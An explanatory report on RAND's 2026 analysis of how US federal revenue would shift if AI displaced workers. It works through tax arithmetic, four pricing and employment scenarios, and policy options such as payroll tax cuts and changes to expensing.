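# RAND's 2026 analysis of federal revenue and tax options if AI replaces workers

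## How federal taxes depend on wages

On 25 August 2026 RAND, a nonprofit US research institute, published *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study of how the federal budget would change if artificial intelligence did work that people now do for pay. Price and Suresh (2026) concluded that federal revenue is highly vulnerable to such a change, and that extra corporate profits from AI would not make up for the lost taxes on pay unless Congress raised corporate tax rates substantially. In a follow-up brief published on 18 November, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Wenger, Price and Martineau (2026) estimated that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of US working hours over the next 15 years, with the heaviest losses among well-paid people such as lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals. Displacement here means losing jobs or hours because AI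 does the work, whether or not the worker later finds something else. The Diller-von Furstenberg Family Foundation and Pershing Square Philanthropies paid for the research.

### What the government collects

The federal government raises most of its money from two taxes. The table shows receipts for fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025. The dollar amounts and shares of GDP come from the *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes the budget for Congress. The shares of revenue follow from the dollar amounts.

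| Source | Billions of dollars | Share of revenue | Share of GDP | 50-year average, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | 2,656 | 50.7% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Payroll taxes | 1,748 | 33.4% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Corporate income tax | 452 | 8.6% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Customs duties | 195 | 3.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Other | 183 | 3.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Total | 5,235 | 100% | 17.3% | 17.3% |

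The individual income tax applies to nearly all personal income: wages, interest, dividends, pensions, profits from selling shares or property, and a person's share of profits from partnerships and other businesses that don't pay corporate tax. Payroll taxes apply only to wages and mostly fund Social Security (the public pension system) and Medicare (health insurance for older people). The corporate income tax applies to corporate profits. "Other" includes excise taxes on particular goods, estate and gift taxes, fees and fines, and payments from the Federal Reserve. The United States has no federal sales tax or value-added tax, which is unusual among rich countries.

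Total receipts rose to $5.40 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). Receipts covered about 73 percent of the $7.40 trillion in spending, and the deficit was 6.2 percent of GDP. Net income from tariffs, which had looked like a growing alternative to taxes on income, fell 11 percent to about $173 billion after the Supreme Court struck down a large portion of them and the Treasury refunded $145 billion. American Action Forum (2026), a center-right think tank, reported that in the first ten months of the year, individual income tax receipts were $164 billion higher than a year earlier and payroll tax receipts were $42 billion higher. It attributed the increases to rising wages and salaries. Corporate income tax receipts fell by $94 billion.

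### Three figures for the share that comes from labor

Published estimates of the share of federal revenue that depends on labor include two-thirds, three-quarters and 84 percent. They use much the same data and differ mostly in how much of the individual income tax they count as depending on labor.

Individual income and payroll taxes made up 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024, according to Price and Suresh. CBO's figures give the same share, with $2,426 billion of individual income tax and $1,709 billion of payroll tax out of $4,918 billion in total revenue. The share was also 84 percent in fiscal 2025. Price and Suresh describe both taxes as coming from labor income, which is too strong because the individual income tax also covers dividends, capital gains and business profits. Receipts from those sources might well rise if AI made companies more profitable. The share of revenue that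 depends on pay is therefore at most 84 percent.

*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) excludes business and investment income, to which it attributes roughly a fifth of the individual income tax. Korinek is an economist who also sits unpaid on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, and Lockwood is an economist at the University of Virginia. In the 2023 data they use, payroll taxes made up about 36 percent of federal revenue and individual income taxes about 49 percent. Four-fifths of 49 is about 39, and adding 36 gives 75 percent, their "about three quarters." But the remaining four-fifths of the income tax includes tax on retirement income as well as on wages. A retired teacher keeps paying tax on a pension whatever AI does to teaching jobs, so this figure too is somewhat high as a measure of the revenue displacement could affect.

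In Wenger's brief, taxes on labor make up two-thirds of federal revenue. These are payroll taxes plus the part of the individual income tax that falls on wages and other pay for work. Two-thirds of fiscal 2025 revenue is about $3,490 billion. Payroll taxes supply $1,748 billion of that, so income tax on pay would have to supply the other $1,742 billion, or about 66 percent of the individual income tax. Korinek and Lockwood put that share at four-fifths, 14 points higher. Retirement income could plausibly account for the gap, though this is an inference from the totals. Two-thirds is the best of the three figures for estimating what happens to revenue when pay disappears. It is about $900 billion a year lower than the 84 percent figure, a difference twice as large as what the corporate income tax raises.

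The reported split between income and payroll tax revenue is also inexact. Employers send the Treasury both taxes in combined payments, and as CBO explains, the Treasury cannot tell them apart. It first divides the money using estimates made in advance, then corrects the division when tax returns come in. In 2024, the correction moved $34 billion from income taxes to payroll taxes without changing the total.

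### The rates

Employees and employers each pay Social Security tax of 6.2 percent of wages, up to a cap that rises each year with average wages. The cap for 2026 is $184,500, so wages of $184,500 and wages of $5 million generate the same combined tax of $22,878. Employees and employers also each pay Medicare tax of 1.45 percent on all wages, and an unmarried employee pays another 0.9 percent on wages above $200,000.

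Each individual income tax rate applies only to the income within its bracket. A single person first subtracts a standard deduction, $16,100 in 2026, and the rest is taxable income.

| Rate | Taxable income of a single person, 2026 |
|---|---|
| 10% | up to $12,400 |
| 12% | $12,400 to $50,400 |
| 22% | $50,400 to $105,700 |
| 24% | $105,700 to $201,775 |
| 32% | $201,775 to $256,225 |
| 35% | $256,225 to $640,600 |
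| 37% | above $640,600 |

Capital income, which comes from owning assets, is taxed differently from wages. Corporations pay a flat 21 percent on profits. The top rate on gains from selling shares held for more than a year is 23.8 percent, which combines a 20 percent capital gains rate and a 3.8 percent surtax on investment income. The same top rate applies to most dividends from US companies. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* compares these rates with the 37 percent top rate on wages and adds that much capital sits in retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which the tax code shelters.

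The timing of a tax matters as much as its rate. Workers owe tax on wages in the year they earn them, but shareholders owe nothing on a rise in their shares' value until they sell. If they die still holding the shares, nobody ever pays income tax on the gain up to that point. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, a brief for the left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) point out that very wealthy people often arrange to receive most of their income as gains on assets they haven't sold.

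### When a salary becomes a profit

Suppose a corporation employs a single lawyer at $300,000 a year, and the lawyer has no other income. At 2026 rates the federal government collects three amounts on that salary:

- $15,789 in payroll tax from the employer
- $16,689 in payroll tax from the lawyer
- $68,134 in income tax, on taxable income of $283,900

The government collects a total of $100,612, about 32 percent of the $315,789 the firm spends on the lawyer's salary and the employer's payroll tax.

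Now suppose the firm replaces the lawyer with an AI system that costs almost nothing to run, the lawyer finds no other work, and the firm does not cut its prices. The firm's profit rises by $315,789, and it pays $66,316 in corporate tax on that increase. If it keeps the rest, the government collects nothing more for now, so revenue is $34,296 lower than before, a fall of about a third.

If the firm pays the remaining $249,473 out as dividends, and every shareholder pays the top rate of 23.8 percent, the government collects another $59,375. The total is then $125,690, which is more than it collected on the salary. The same steps for a lower and a higher salary give this:

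| Salary | Cost to the firm | Federal tax on the job | Federal tax, profit retained | Federal tax, profit paid out at top rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $64,590 | $14,200 | $13,564 | $25,708 |
| $300,000 | $315,789 | $100,612 | $66,316 | $125,690 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,025,939 | $379,078 | $215,447 | $408,344 |

Replacing a $60,000 worker with AI costs the government almost nothing, even when the firm retains the profit, because the worker's income and payroll taxes together come to 22 percent of the cost of the job and the corporate tax rate is 21 percent. At $1 million, the government loses 43 percent of the tax revenue from the job. RAND puts so much weight on white-collar jobs because losing positions at the top of the pay scale reduces federal revenue far more than losing the same number in the middle.

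With profits retained, a corporate rate of 32 percent would match the tax on the $300,000 lawyer, and 37 percent would match the tax on the $1 million employee. The combined tax on labor reaches about 40 percent, close to twice the 21 percent corporate rate, only on the last dollars of very high salaries. By this rough check, Price and Suresh's statement that corporate rates would have to about double to match the rates on labor applies only at the very top of the pay scale, at least with statutory rates and a single earner. A spouse's income would push more of the lawyer's salary into higher brackets and raise the break-even rate somewhat.

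The last column of the table is an upper limit because it assumes that every shareholder pays the top rate on dividends. Retirement accounts and endowments pay no tax on dividends when they receive them. If half the profit from replacing the lawyer went to such holders, the government would collect $96,003, slightly less than it did on the salary. To collect the same amount as before, it would need about 58 percent of the dividends to go to people who pay the full rate. People disagree about how much capital income is actually taxed, and much of the argument over taxing capital depends on that share.

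Changing other assumptions can raise or lower federal revenue. Many law firms are partnerships, which pay no corporate tax. Their partners would report the saving as personal income and owe about $116,800 on it at the 37 percent rate, so the government would collect more than it did before the lawyer was replaced. If the lawyer finds another job, the government also collects tax on the new salary. If competition forces the firm to pass its savings on to clients, the extra profit disappears, along with the corporate tax on it. RAND models this case as "at-cost pricing," alongside monopoly pricing. If the firm pays an AI company for the system, part of the profit moves to that company, which may have large deductions of its own.

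### The labor share

Economists track the same shift across the whole economy with the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest goes to owners as profits, interest and rent. The US labor share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank that favors technology-friendly policy and sees this as a sign of stability. Korinek and Lockwood stress that the share has declined in recent decades. Both descriptions can be true, because a decline within that seven-point range can still involve a lot of money. US GDP was about $30 trillion in fiscal 2025, so one percent of it is about $300 billion a year.

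The labor share is only a rough guide to tax revenue. It counts benefits such as employer health insurance, which are largely exempt from income and payroll tax. It also doesn't show how pay is distributed among workers. If the $300,000 lawyer's job disappeared and five $60,000 jobs appeared elsewhere, total wages would stay the same and the labor share would barely change. But federal tax on those wages would fall from $100,612 to $71,000, because none of the five salaries would reach the upper brackets. AI could therefore reduce revenue without reducing workers' total pay if it shifted pay from the highest earners toward the middle, or raise revenue if it concentrated pay among fewer people.

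### Expensing

The lawyer example left out the cost of the AI. A company normally deducts the cost of equipment from its profits over the years it expects to use the equipment. Expensing lets it deduct the full cost in the year of purchase. Congress has allowed expensing at various times, most recently bringing it back in the 2017 tax law and making it permanent in 2025.

Wamhoff and colleagues argue that expensing encourages firms to choose machines over workers, and illustrate this with two companies that each spend $500,000 over ten years. One buys a machine, perhaps with a loan that it repays over the decade, and deducts the full $500,000 in the first year. The other pays an employee $50,000 a year and deducts the wages as it pays them. At the 21 percent corporate rate, the first company saves $105,000 in tax immediately, while the second saves $10,500 in each of the ten years. Both save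 $105,000 in total, but the first company gets its savings sooner. At a 5 percent discount rate, the second company's savings are worth about $85,000 at the start, so the machine's tax advantage is close to $20,000, or 4 percent of its price.

A company that pays cash for the machine on the first day deducts the money when it spends it, as it does with wages, so a defender of expensing would say the two are treated equally. With the loan in this example, the company deducts the price years before it has paid it, and it can usually deduct the interest as well. Wamhoff and colleagues note that even many supporters of expensing see that combination as a potential tax shelter. They describe an alternative, economic depreciation, under which the company would deduct the machine's price gradually as the machine wears out.

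Payroll taxes are the larger difference between the two companies, although the ITEP comparison excludes them. On wages of $50,000 a year, the employer and employee together owe $7,650, or $76,500 over the decade, while no payroll tax is due on the machine.

Expensing benefits whichever company buys the chips and servers, and the benefit can be large. If the law firm in the earlier example spent its first year's saving of $315,789 on its own servers, it would have no extra taxable profit that year, and the $66,316 of corporate tax would drop to zero. A company that rents a model by subscription does not benefit from expensing, because it deducts the fee as it pays, just as it would a salary.

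Corporate tax receipts have already fallen under the 2025 law. BusinessWorld (2025) reported that gross corporate collections dropped by $79 billion in fiscal 2025, with about $45 billion of the drop in September, as new deductions for equipment and research took effect retroactively to January. Postponed filing deadlines also explain part of the year's decline, since CBO estimates that they had pushed $35 billion of payments into the start of fiscal 2024, which inflated that year's receipts. Receipts fell again, by 24 percent, over the first ten months of fiscal 2026, which American Action Forum attributes to the law's business provisions, including larger investment deductions. Some of this revenue will return, because a company that writes off a server in 2026 has nothing left to deduct on it in 2027. But as long as equipment spending keeps growing, each year's new write-offs will exceed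 the deductions that companies have already used up on older equipment.

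## What RAND modeled and what it found

When AI takes over a lawyer's job, the government may collect more or less tax, depending on where the lawyer's old salary goes. Price and Suresh studied the same problem for the whole economy. RAND's *Carter C. Price — Publications* lists their first version as a 2025 working paper, a format RAND uses for early results. The report of 25 August 2026, which has the same title and went through RAND's peer review, replaces the working paper.

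The brief of 18 November, by Wenger, Carter Price and Monique Martineau, is shorter and written for policymakers. It describes four scenarios for federal revenue and a second project in which RAND researchers searched the existing tax code for provisions that Congress could adjust. The brief has a different project number from the August report, which suggests that it draws on more than that one study.

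Two foundations paid for the research, one belonging to the media executive Barry Diller and the designer Diane von Furstenberg, and the other to the investor Bill Ackman. The Nick and Leslie Hanauer Foundation provided the first money for the budget model behind the estimates. Nick Hanauer is a venture capitalist who has campaigned for years for higher taxes on the rich. This background is relevant to RAND's recommendation to rely less on taxes on wages, though it is no reason to doubt the arithmetic.

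### The budget model

The estimates come from the RAND von Furstenberg Family Budget Model Initiative, which Wenger, an economist, runs with Price, a mathematician. Wenger described it in a RAND podcast, *Breaking Down the Federal Budget* (2026). Its main tools are a tax module and a spending module. To build the tax module, the team used AI to split the federal tax code into small pieces, label each rule and type of taxpayer, and connect them to tax forms and the people and companies that file them. The team aims to trace how a change in one provision interacts with others, then add up individual responses to see the effect on whole markets. RAND can also project 25 years ahead, while CBO usually estimates a bill's cost over ten years.

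This detail is of limited help on the question of AI and jobs, because a tax model can calculate quite precisely the tax owed on a given set of incomes but can't determine what incomes people would have after AI had taken over their work. Wenger said that economists can predict how companies will respond to a higher corporate tax rate because Congress has changed the rate many times, but that for an unprecedented shock, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, modelers have to rely on theory and the particular circumstances. Large-scale replacement of workers by AI is also unprecedented, so RAND's results depend mostly on what the researchers assumed about jobs and prices.

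### Two questions, four scenarios

RAND reduced those assumptions to two questions: whether displaced workers find new jobs, and whether the companies that own AI charge monopoly prices or compete until prices fall to cost. Each question has two answers, which gives four scenarios.

In the **monopoly pricing, new jobs** scenario, displaced workers find other work at similar pay, so total wages return to where they started. The owners of AI charge nearly as much as the human work used to cost, so prices stay about the same and most of what employers used to pay those workers becomes profit. Revenue from payroll taxes and income tax on wages recovers. Corporate tax revenue rises, and some of the profit reaches shareholders who pay tax on dividends and capital gains. The government ends up with more revenue than before.

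The economy also produces more in this scenario, because displaced workers take new jobs while AI does their old work. Federal revenue rises because there is more income to tax. This can happen even if the new jobs pay less than the old ones. In the $300,000 lawyer example, the government lost $34,296 when the firm kept its savings as profit, and it would recover that amount if the lawyer found a job paying about $116,000.

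In the **monopoly pricing, no new jobs** scenario, most of the old wages again become profit and corporate tax revenue again rises, but nobody pays payroll or income tax on the lost wages. The displaced workers also cut their spending, an effect Price and Suresh stress because most households fund their spending from wages. Shops, restaurants and builders lose sales, and their profits and payrolls shrink.

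In the **at-cost pricing, new jobs** scenario, competition pushes the price of AI down to the cost of inference (the computing needed to run a trained model). Workers find new jobs at similar pay, so labor tax revenue recovers, and their pay buys more because many services have become cheap. Corporate tax revenue falls because firms that used to sell those services at a profit either match the low price or close.

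**At-cost pricing, no new jobs.** The government loses labor taxes. It gets no extra corporate tax to offset the loss because the savings from AI go to customers as lower prices. A business customer might earn more for a while as its costs drop, and would pay corporate tax on the increase until competition forced it to cut its own prices. A household that pays $500 for legal work that used to cost $5,000 owes no federal tax on the $4,500 it saves, and no federal sales tax when it spends the money on something else.

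### The 10 percent shock in numbers

Price and Suresh ran the framework on a hypothetical case in which AI displaces all human labor and a transitional case in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce. RAND's summary of their report gives the direction of the effects but no totals. A repost of the November brief gives totals for three scenarios. Revenue rises by 1.0 percent of GDP with monopoly pricing and new jobs, falls by 1.3 percent with monopoly pricing and no new jobs, and falls by 1.6 percent in the worst case, which by the framework's logic should be at-cost pricing with no new jobs. These totals are second-hand, so they are worth checking against the size of the taxes involved.

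Federal revenue is 17.3 percent of GDP, and two-thirds of it comes from labor taxes, so labor taxes are about 11.5 percent of GDP. If 10 percent of wages disappeared evenly across the pay scale, the government would lose about 1.2 percent of GDP, roughly $350 billion a year at fiscal 2025 levels. If the lost wages all came from jobs like the $300,000 lawyer's, the loss would be about 1.4 percent of GDP, because federal taxes take about 34 cents of each dollar of that salary, compared with about 27 cents of the average dollar of wages.

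Wages and salaries are about 43 percent of GDP, so cutting them by a tenth would save employers 4.3 percent of GDP. Employers would also save their share of payroll tax on those wages, bringing the total to about 4.6 percent of GDP. If all of it became profit and companies paid the full 21 percent tax rate on it, corporate tax revenue would rise by about 1.0 percent of GDP.

With at-cost pricing, there is no extra profit, and existing profits may fall. If firms lost all their profit on the tenth of the economy that AI took over, the government would lose a tenth of corporate tax revenue, or about 0.15 percent of GDP. The table shows the combined change in annual revenue for each scenario, as a percentage of GDP.

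| Scenario | Labor taxes | Corporate tax | Total, rough estimate | Total, repost of the brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly pricing, new jobs | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Monopoly pricing, no new jobs | −1.2 to −1.4 | +1.0 | −0.2 to −0.5 | −1.3 |
| At-cost pricing, new jobs | 0 | 0 to −0.15 | 0 to −0.15 | – |
| At-cost pricing, no new jobs | −1.2 to −1.4 | 0 to −0.15 | −1.2 to −1.6 | −1.6 |

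The rough estimates closely match the best and worst cases, so the reposted totals are probably right and probably refer to the 10 percent shock. They couldn't refer to full displacement, because losing all labor taxes under at-cost pricing would cost at least 11.5 percent of GDP.

For monopoly pricing with no new jobs, the repost gives a loss of 1.3 percent of GDP, more than twice the rough estimate. Lost spending could explain most of the difference. The lawyer took home $215,177 after tax. If the lawyer used to spend all of it and now spends nothing, other businesses lose that much in sales. The law firm's profit rises by $315,789, but if those other businesses can't cut their costs, profits across the economy rise by only $100,612. Corporate tax on that is $21,129, so the government's net loss on the job grows from $34,296 to $79,483. Applied to 10 percent of wages, the same reasoning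 gives a loss of 0.9 to 1.1 percent of GDP. Layoffs at the businesses that lost sales could account for the rest.

A weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that the AI owners don't spend their new profits. If they invested the money in data centers, or paid it to shareholders who spent it, other businesses would gain sales to replace the ones they had lost, and the loss would be closer to 0.5 percent of GDP than to 1.3 percent. So a good part of RAND's result for this scenario probably reflects a judgment about what owners do with their profits.

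The size of the shock is also uncertain. The rough estimates assume a loss of 10 percent of total wages, but RAND's scenario displaces 10 percent of workers. If those workers earned 1.5 times the average wage, 15 percent of total wages would disappear. Labor tax revenue would then fall by about 1.7 percent of GDP, before accounting for the higher tax rates those workers pay.

### Full displacement

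The pricing question matters far more if AI replaces all human labor than if it replaces 10 percent. RAND gives no percentages to compare for full replacement, but the same arithmetic shows the rough scale.

In the scenario with monopoly pricing and no new jobs, the government loses labor taxes worth 11.5 percent of GDP. Employers save about 46 percent of GDP in wages and payroll tax, and taxing those savings at the 21 percent corporate rate raises 9.7 percent of GDP. Total revenue falls from 17.3 to about 15.4 percent of GDP.

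With at-cost pricing, the federal government would lose all of its labor taxes and most of its corporate tax. The remaining revenue, from tariffs, excise taxes, estate taxes, and income tax on investments and pensions, would be about 4.3 percent of GDP, or about a quarter of what the government collects now. Even that estimate is optimistic, because dividends and capital gains would shrink along with corporate profits.

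The milder result under monopoly pricing depends on companies actually paying the 21 percent corporate tax rate. Corporate profits in the national accounts are roughly $4 trillion a year, and the corporate tax raised $452 billion in fiscal 2025, or about 11 percent of those profits. The true rate on taxable corporations is somewhat higher, because the $4 trillion includes companies whose owners pay the tax on their personal returns. But at 11 percent, the new profits would bring in only about 5 percent of GDP, and total revenue would fall by more than 6 percent of GDP.

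The best defense of Price and Suresh's statement that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double may be that companies pay much less than the 21 percent statutory rate. To replace all labor taxes, the government would have to collect about 25 percent of the money that had been going to wages and payroll tax. That is only four points above the statutory rate, but more than twice the roughly 11 percent of national-accounts profits that corporations pay, so doubling looks about right. The report's best-case gain of 1.0 percent of GDP looks generous, because it requires companies to pay nearly the full 21 percent on their new profits. At 11 percent, the gain would be about half as large.

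Full displacement is best read as a limiting case. If nobody earned wages, hardly anyone could buy what the AI companies sold at monopoly prices, so the companies would not earn the profits assumed in the calculation unless the government or the owners gave people money to spend. Price and Suresh recommend planning for a universal income or similar program, which could help households keep spending if labor income fell sharply.

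### Why high earners matter

The top tenth of Americans by income receive about half of all pretax income and pay about 76 percent of the individual income tax. On average, a dollar of their income brings in about three times as much income tax as a dollar of anyone else's. This is why Price and Suresh expect the loss of well-paid office jobs to have an outsize effect on federal revenue.

The 76 percent figure overstates the revenue at risk. It is close to the share the Internal Revenue Service reported for 2021, when capital gains were unusually large. The share for 2022 was about 72 percent. The figure also includes tax on investments, which high earners would still pay after AI took their jobs. They might pay more of it if AI made companies more profitable.

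The third reason is payroll tax, which, unlike income tax, takes a smaller share of high salaries because Social Security tax is capped. Employer and employee together owe 15.3 percent on a $60,000 salary but 10.8 percent on a $300,000 salary. Income tax takes about 8 percent of the smaller salary and 23 percent of the larger one, nearly three times the share. Together, the two taxes come to about 24 percent of the $60,000 salary and 34 percent of the $300,000 salary, about 1.4 times the share.

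The bigger effect is that well-paid workers have more income to tax. One $300,000 job brings in as much federal tax as seven $60,000 jobs. If AI replaced 10 percent of the workforce, mostly junior office staff on ordinary salaries, the revenue loss would be near the bottom of the range. The loss would be several times larger if the displaced workers were mostly partners, senior engineers and fund managers.

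### How a recession can end in higher revenue

Price and Suresh write that even if displaced workers find new jobs with similar pay, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to a recession. This seems to contradict RAND's finding that revenue rises by 1.0 percent of GDP in the scenario with monopoly pricing and new jobs.

The 1.0 percent gain and the recession can both be true because they happen at different times. Revenue settles 1.0 percent higher once everyone is working again, and the recession comes before that, while people are looking for work. The scenarios describe end points and have no timetable. The cost of getting there depends on how fast people lose their jobs and how long they take to find new ones.

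If AI displaced 10 percent of the US labor force of about 170 million at once, 17 million people would be out of work, and unemployment would rise by about twice as much as it did in the recession of 2007 to 2009. If these workers took an average of six months to find jobs with similar pay, the government would lose about half a year of labor tax on their wages, or $175 billion to $220 billion. That estimate excludes the effects of lower spending, unemployment benefits and falling profits at other businesses.

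If the same displacement were spread evenly over 15 years, about 1.1 million people would lose their jobs to AI each year, fewer than US employers already lay off in a typical month. With the same six months of searching, the yearly loss would be $12 billion to $15 billion, less than 1 percent of the fiscal 2026 deficit. The effect on the budget would not look like a recession, provided that the new jobs existed and paid about as well.

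The comparison with a recession also applies only to the size of the loss. In fiscal 2009 federal receipts fell by about 17 percent, largely because corporate profits and capital gains collapsed, though Congress had also cut taxes. AI sold at monopoly prices would raise profits, so it would hurt corporate tax revenue far less. In fiscal 2020 receipts fell by only about 1 percent, although unemployment had reached 14.8 percent that spring. The people who lost their jobs in the pandemic were mostly low-paid, and low-paid jobs bring in little income tax. If AI replaced well-paid office workers, fewer people would have to lose their jobs for revenue to fall by the same amount, and politicians who watched only the unemployment rate might notice the loss late.

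### Falling prices

Price and Suresh also describe a risk that doesn't depend on job losses. The government taxes dollar amounts of pay, profit and sales. If cheap AI lowered prices across the economy, GDP in dollars could shrink, and federal revenue with it, even if people received the same amount of goods and services.

A 5 percent fall in prices and incomes would cost the government about $260 billion a year at fiscal 2025 levels. Some federal spending wouldn't fall with them. By law, Social Security benefits rise when prices do but aren't reduced when prices fall. The national debt is also fixed in dollars. Wenger put it at about one year's output in the February podcast, so a 5 percent fall in prices would bring it to about 105 percent of a year's output.

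Measuring revenue as a share of GDP can hide this problem. If revenue and GDP both fall by 5 percent, revenue is still 17.3 percent of GDP, but the government has less money to pay the same interest. Results for at-cost pricing are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether they are shares of the old GDP or the new one.

AI could cause a general fall in prices, but probably only if it displaced workers quickly, which fits poorly with a change spread over 15 years. Televisions and computers have become much cheaper over the past few decades, yet overall prices kept rising because people spent the savings on other things. The Federal Reserve also aims for 2 percent inflation and can cut interest rates when prices weaken. For deflation to occur, AI would have to make a large part of the economy cheap faster than people found other uses for their money, and the Federal Reserve would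 have to fail to make up the difference. This would be more likely if millions of people had lost their pay and others were saving because they feared the same.

If customers spent what they saved from at-cost pricing on other things, revenue would fall less than in RAND's worst case. Money that a household no longer paid to a law firm might go to a restaurant or a builder, whose workers and owners would pay tax on it. In the worst case, the displaced workers and the customers' savings both stay idle, and it is not obvious why both would do so for long.

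### An assumed shock

Price and Suresh assumed that AI would displace 10 percent of the workforce to see what would follow, not as a prediction. The figure is close to the November brief's estimate of 10 to 15 percent, but that estimate covers working hours, spread over 15 years, and includes hours lost by people who keep their jobs or find others.

The brief also mentions the budget risk if AI replaced "the top 10 percent of earners." Income tax on pay raises about 5.8 percent of GDP. If the top tenth paid 76 percent of that, the loss of all their jobs would cost the government about 4.4 percent of GDP in income tax alone. The real figure is probably lower, because the richest people get more of their income from investments, but it would still be well above the loss from 10 percent of ordinary wages.

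Price, at least, does not treat large permanent displacement as imminent. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary published two weeks before the brief, Price (2026) warned governments and employers against assuming that permanent automation is "right around the corner." If they did, vital training and career paths could collapse, leaving too few people to do essential work.

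The two questions are also less clear-cut in practice than in the framework. Some displaced workers will find similar jobs, some will take worse ones and some will retire early. The price of AI could be close to cost for routine text and far above it for the best models. Most plausible outcomes therefore fall between the four scenarios, which range from a gain of 1.0 percent of GDP to a loss of 1.6 percent, so revenue could rise or fall. Jobs affect revenue more than pricing does in these scenarios. Under monopoly pricing, revenue differs by 2.3 percent of GDP depending on whether displaced workers find new jobs. If they don't, moving from monopoly to at-cost pricing changes revenue by only 0.3 percent of GDP.

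RAND did not model growth as a separate question. Its new-jobs scenarios include some growth, since people produce new things while AI does their old work, but none has AI speeding up the whole economy for years. Wenger said in February that the government would need both higher taxes and higher productivity to reduce its debt, and hoped that AI would supply some of the productivity. Other budget models start from the possibility that AI will raise productivity.

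The framework also leaves out spending. The RAND researchers estimated income, payroll and corporate taxes for the four scenarios. If displaced workers found no new jobs, the government would also pay more in unemployment benefits, Medicaid (health insurance for people with low incomes) and food assistance, and some older workers would claim Social Security early. The deficit would therefore grow by more than the lost revenue of 1.3 or 1.6 percent of GDP.

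## The tax and budget options RAND sets out

RAND's options are meant to raise the demand for human labor, so that fewer wages disappear, and to replace wage taxes with revenue that doesn't depend on wages. In the November brief, Wenger and colleagues looked for changes to the tax code that could "stabilize revenue while preserving incentives for human employment." The August report by Price and Suresh is mostly about revenue. It recommends moving taxation away from labor income, supporting total spending if AI causes deflation, planning income support, and controlling the owners of AI if they make windfall profits.

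Making people cheaper to employ can conflict with raising revenue. Wages are about 43 percent of GDP, so cutting the payroll tax by one percentage point on all wages would lower the cost of employing people but cost the government about $130 billion a year. The corporate tax raised $452 billion in fiscal 2025 at a rate of 21 percent, or about $21.5 billion per point. Congress would therefore have to raise the corporate rate by about six points to pay for a one-point payroll tax cut, even if companies did nothing to avoid the increase.

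### The Tax Code Analysis Tool

RAND has built a tool for finding tax provisions to adjust. In *Tax Code Analysis Tool 1.0*, Price, Bueno and colleagues (2026) turned Title 26 of the US Code, the federal tax law, into a network of more than 1,900 linked sections. Users can see which sections refer to a given one, find every section on a topic, and compare how complicated the law is for different kinds of taxpayer. The tool also links the text to Internal Revenue Service data on how much money a provision involves.

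RAND probably used this tool to choose the provisions in the November brief, though the evidence is circumstantial. The tool and the brief share a project number, and the brief says the researchers "mapped" provisions of the code, which is what the tool does.

A map of the law can show which provisions affect employers and how much money they involve, but not whether changing one would lead a company to hire anybody. It also leaves out regulations, which contain much of the detail. Wenger told the RAND podcast in February that laws often contain vague words, such as "significant," that regulators must define, and that the team planned to add the regulations later. Their absence matters for one of RAND's targets, the movement of intellectual property abroad, because the law on prices between related companies is very short and Treasury regulations supply most of the rules.

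### Raising the demand for human labor

Labor taxes bring in about $3,490 billion a year from a labor force of about 170 million, or roughly $20,000 per worker. A measure that kept people in work would pay for itself if it cost less than that per job a year.

MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the current effective tax rate at 25.5 percent on labor and 5 percent on software and equipment. It draws on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that this gap has led companies to automate jobs that machines do little or no better than people. Congress could narrow the gap by cutting the employer's half of payroll tax or by making companies deduct equipment more slowly. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalog from a policy center at Vanderbilt University, lists equal treatment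 of labor and capital among its automation taxes, which employers would pay.

The number of jobs such a change would save depends on what AI costs. An employee with a $60,000 salary costs the employer $64,590 with payroll tax. If an AI system that can do the job costs $62,000, the employer saves money by switching, but would keep the employee if Congress abolished the employer's payroll tax. If the system costs $5,000, no plausible tax cut would save the job.

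An AI company with a monopoly might charge $62,000 for a system that costs $5,000 to run. The company could respond to the payroll tax cut by lowering the price to $59,000, and the employee would still lose the job. The tax cut would shift $3,000 from the company's profit to the employer. So this approach works best when AI is expensive to run, which is most likely with new systems and difficult tasks, and is least effective when competition has made AI very cheap.

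A general cut also subsidizes jobs that were never at risk. A one-point payroll tax cut would cost $130 billion and reduce the cost of employing people by only about 1 percent. To pay for itself, it would have to create or save more than 6 million jobs, nearly 4 percent of the labor force, and employers don't usually respond that strongly. A credit limited to new hires would cost less, but some employers would claim it for people they were going to hire anyway.

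An earlier RAND study, *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), used an economic model to examine which kinds of automation a government should encourage. The model distinguishes horizontal automation, which gives machines tasks that people used to do, from vertical automation, which makes machines better at tasks they already do. A law firm automates horizontally when it replaces a researcher with an AI system, and vertically when it replaces its document-search software with a faster version.

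Sytsma tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives across thousands of simulated futures, which differed in how fast automation spread, how much it raised productivity, and how far tasks depended on one another. Sytsma scored the packages on growth in income and inequality, on how often they reached a chosen goal, and on "regret," the gap between a package's result and the best result any package achieved in the same future. If the best package produced 3 percent growth in one future and another produced 2.5 percent, the second package's regret on growth would be half a percentage point. The method is meant to find a policy that does reasonably well in most futures, since nobody knows which one will happen.

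The best packages all included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the goal. Whether to encourage horizontal automation as well depended mainly on how hard new tasks were to automate and how quickly automation spread without help. For a government that wants at least historical rates of growth while managing inequality, Sytsma suggests strong support for vertical automation and moderate limits on horizontal automation. Very fast growth required a narrower set of policies and technological conditions, even if the government accepted more inequality.

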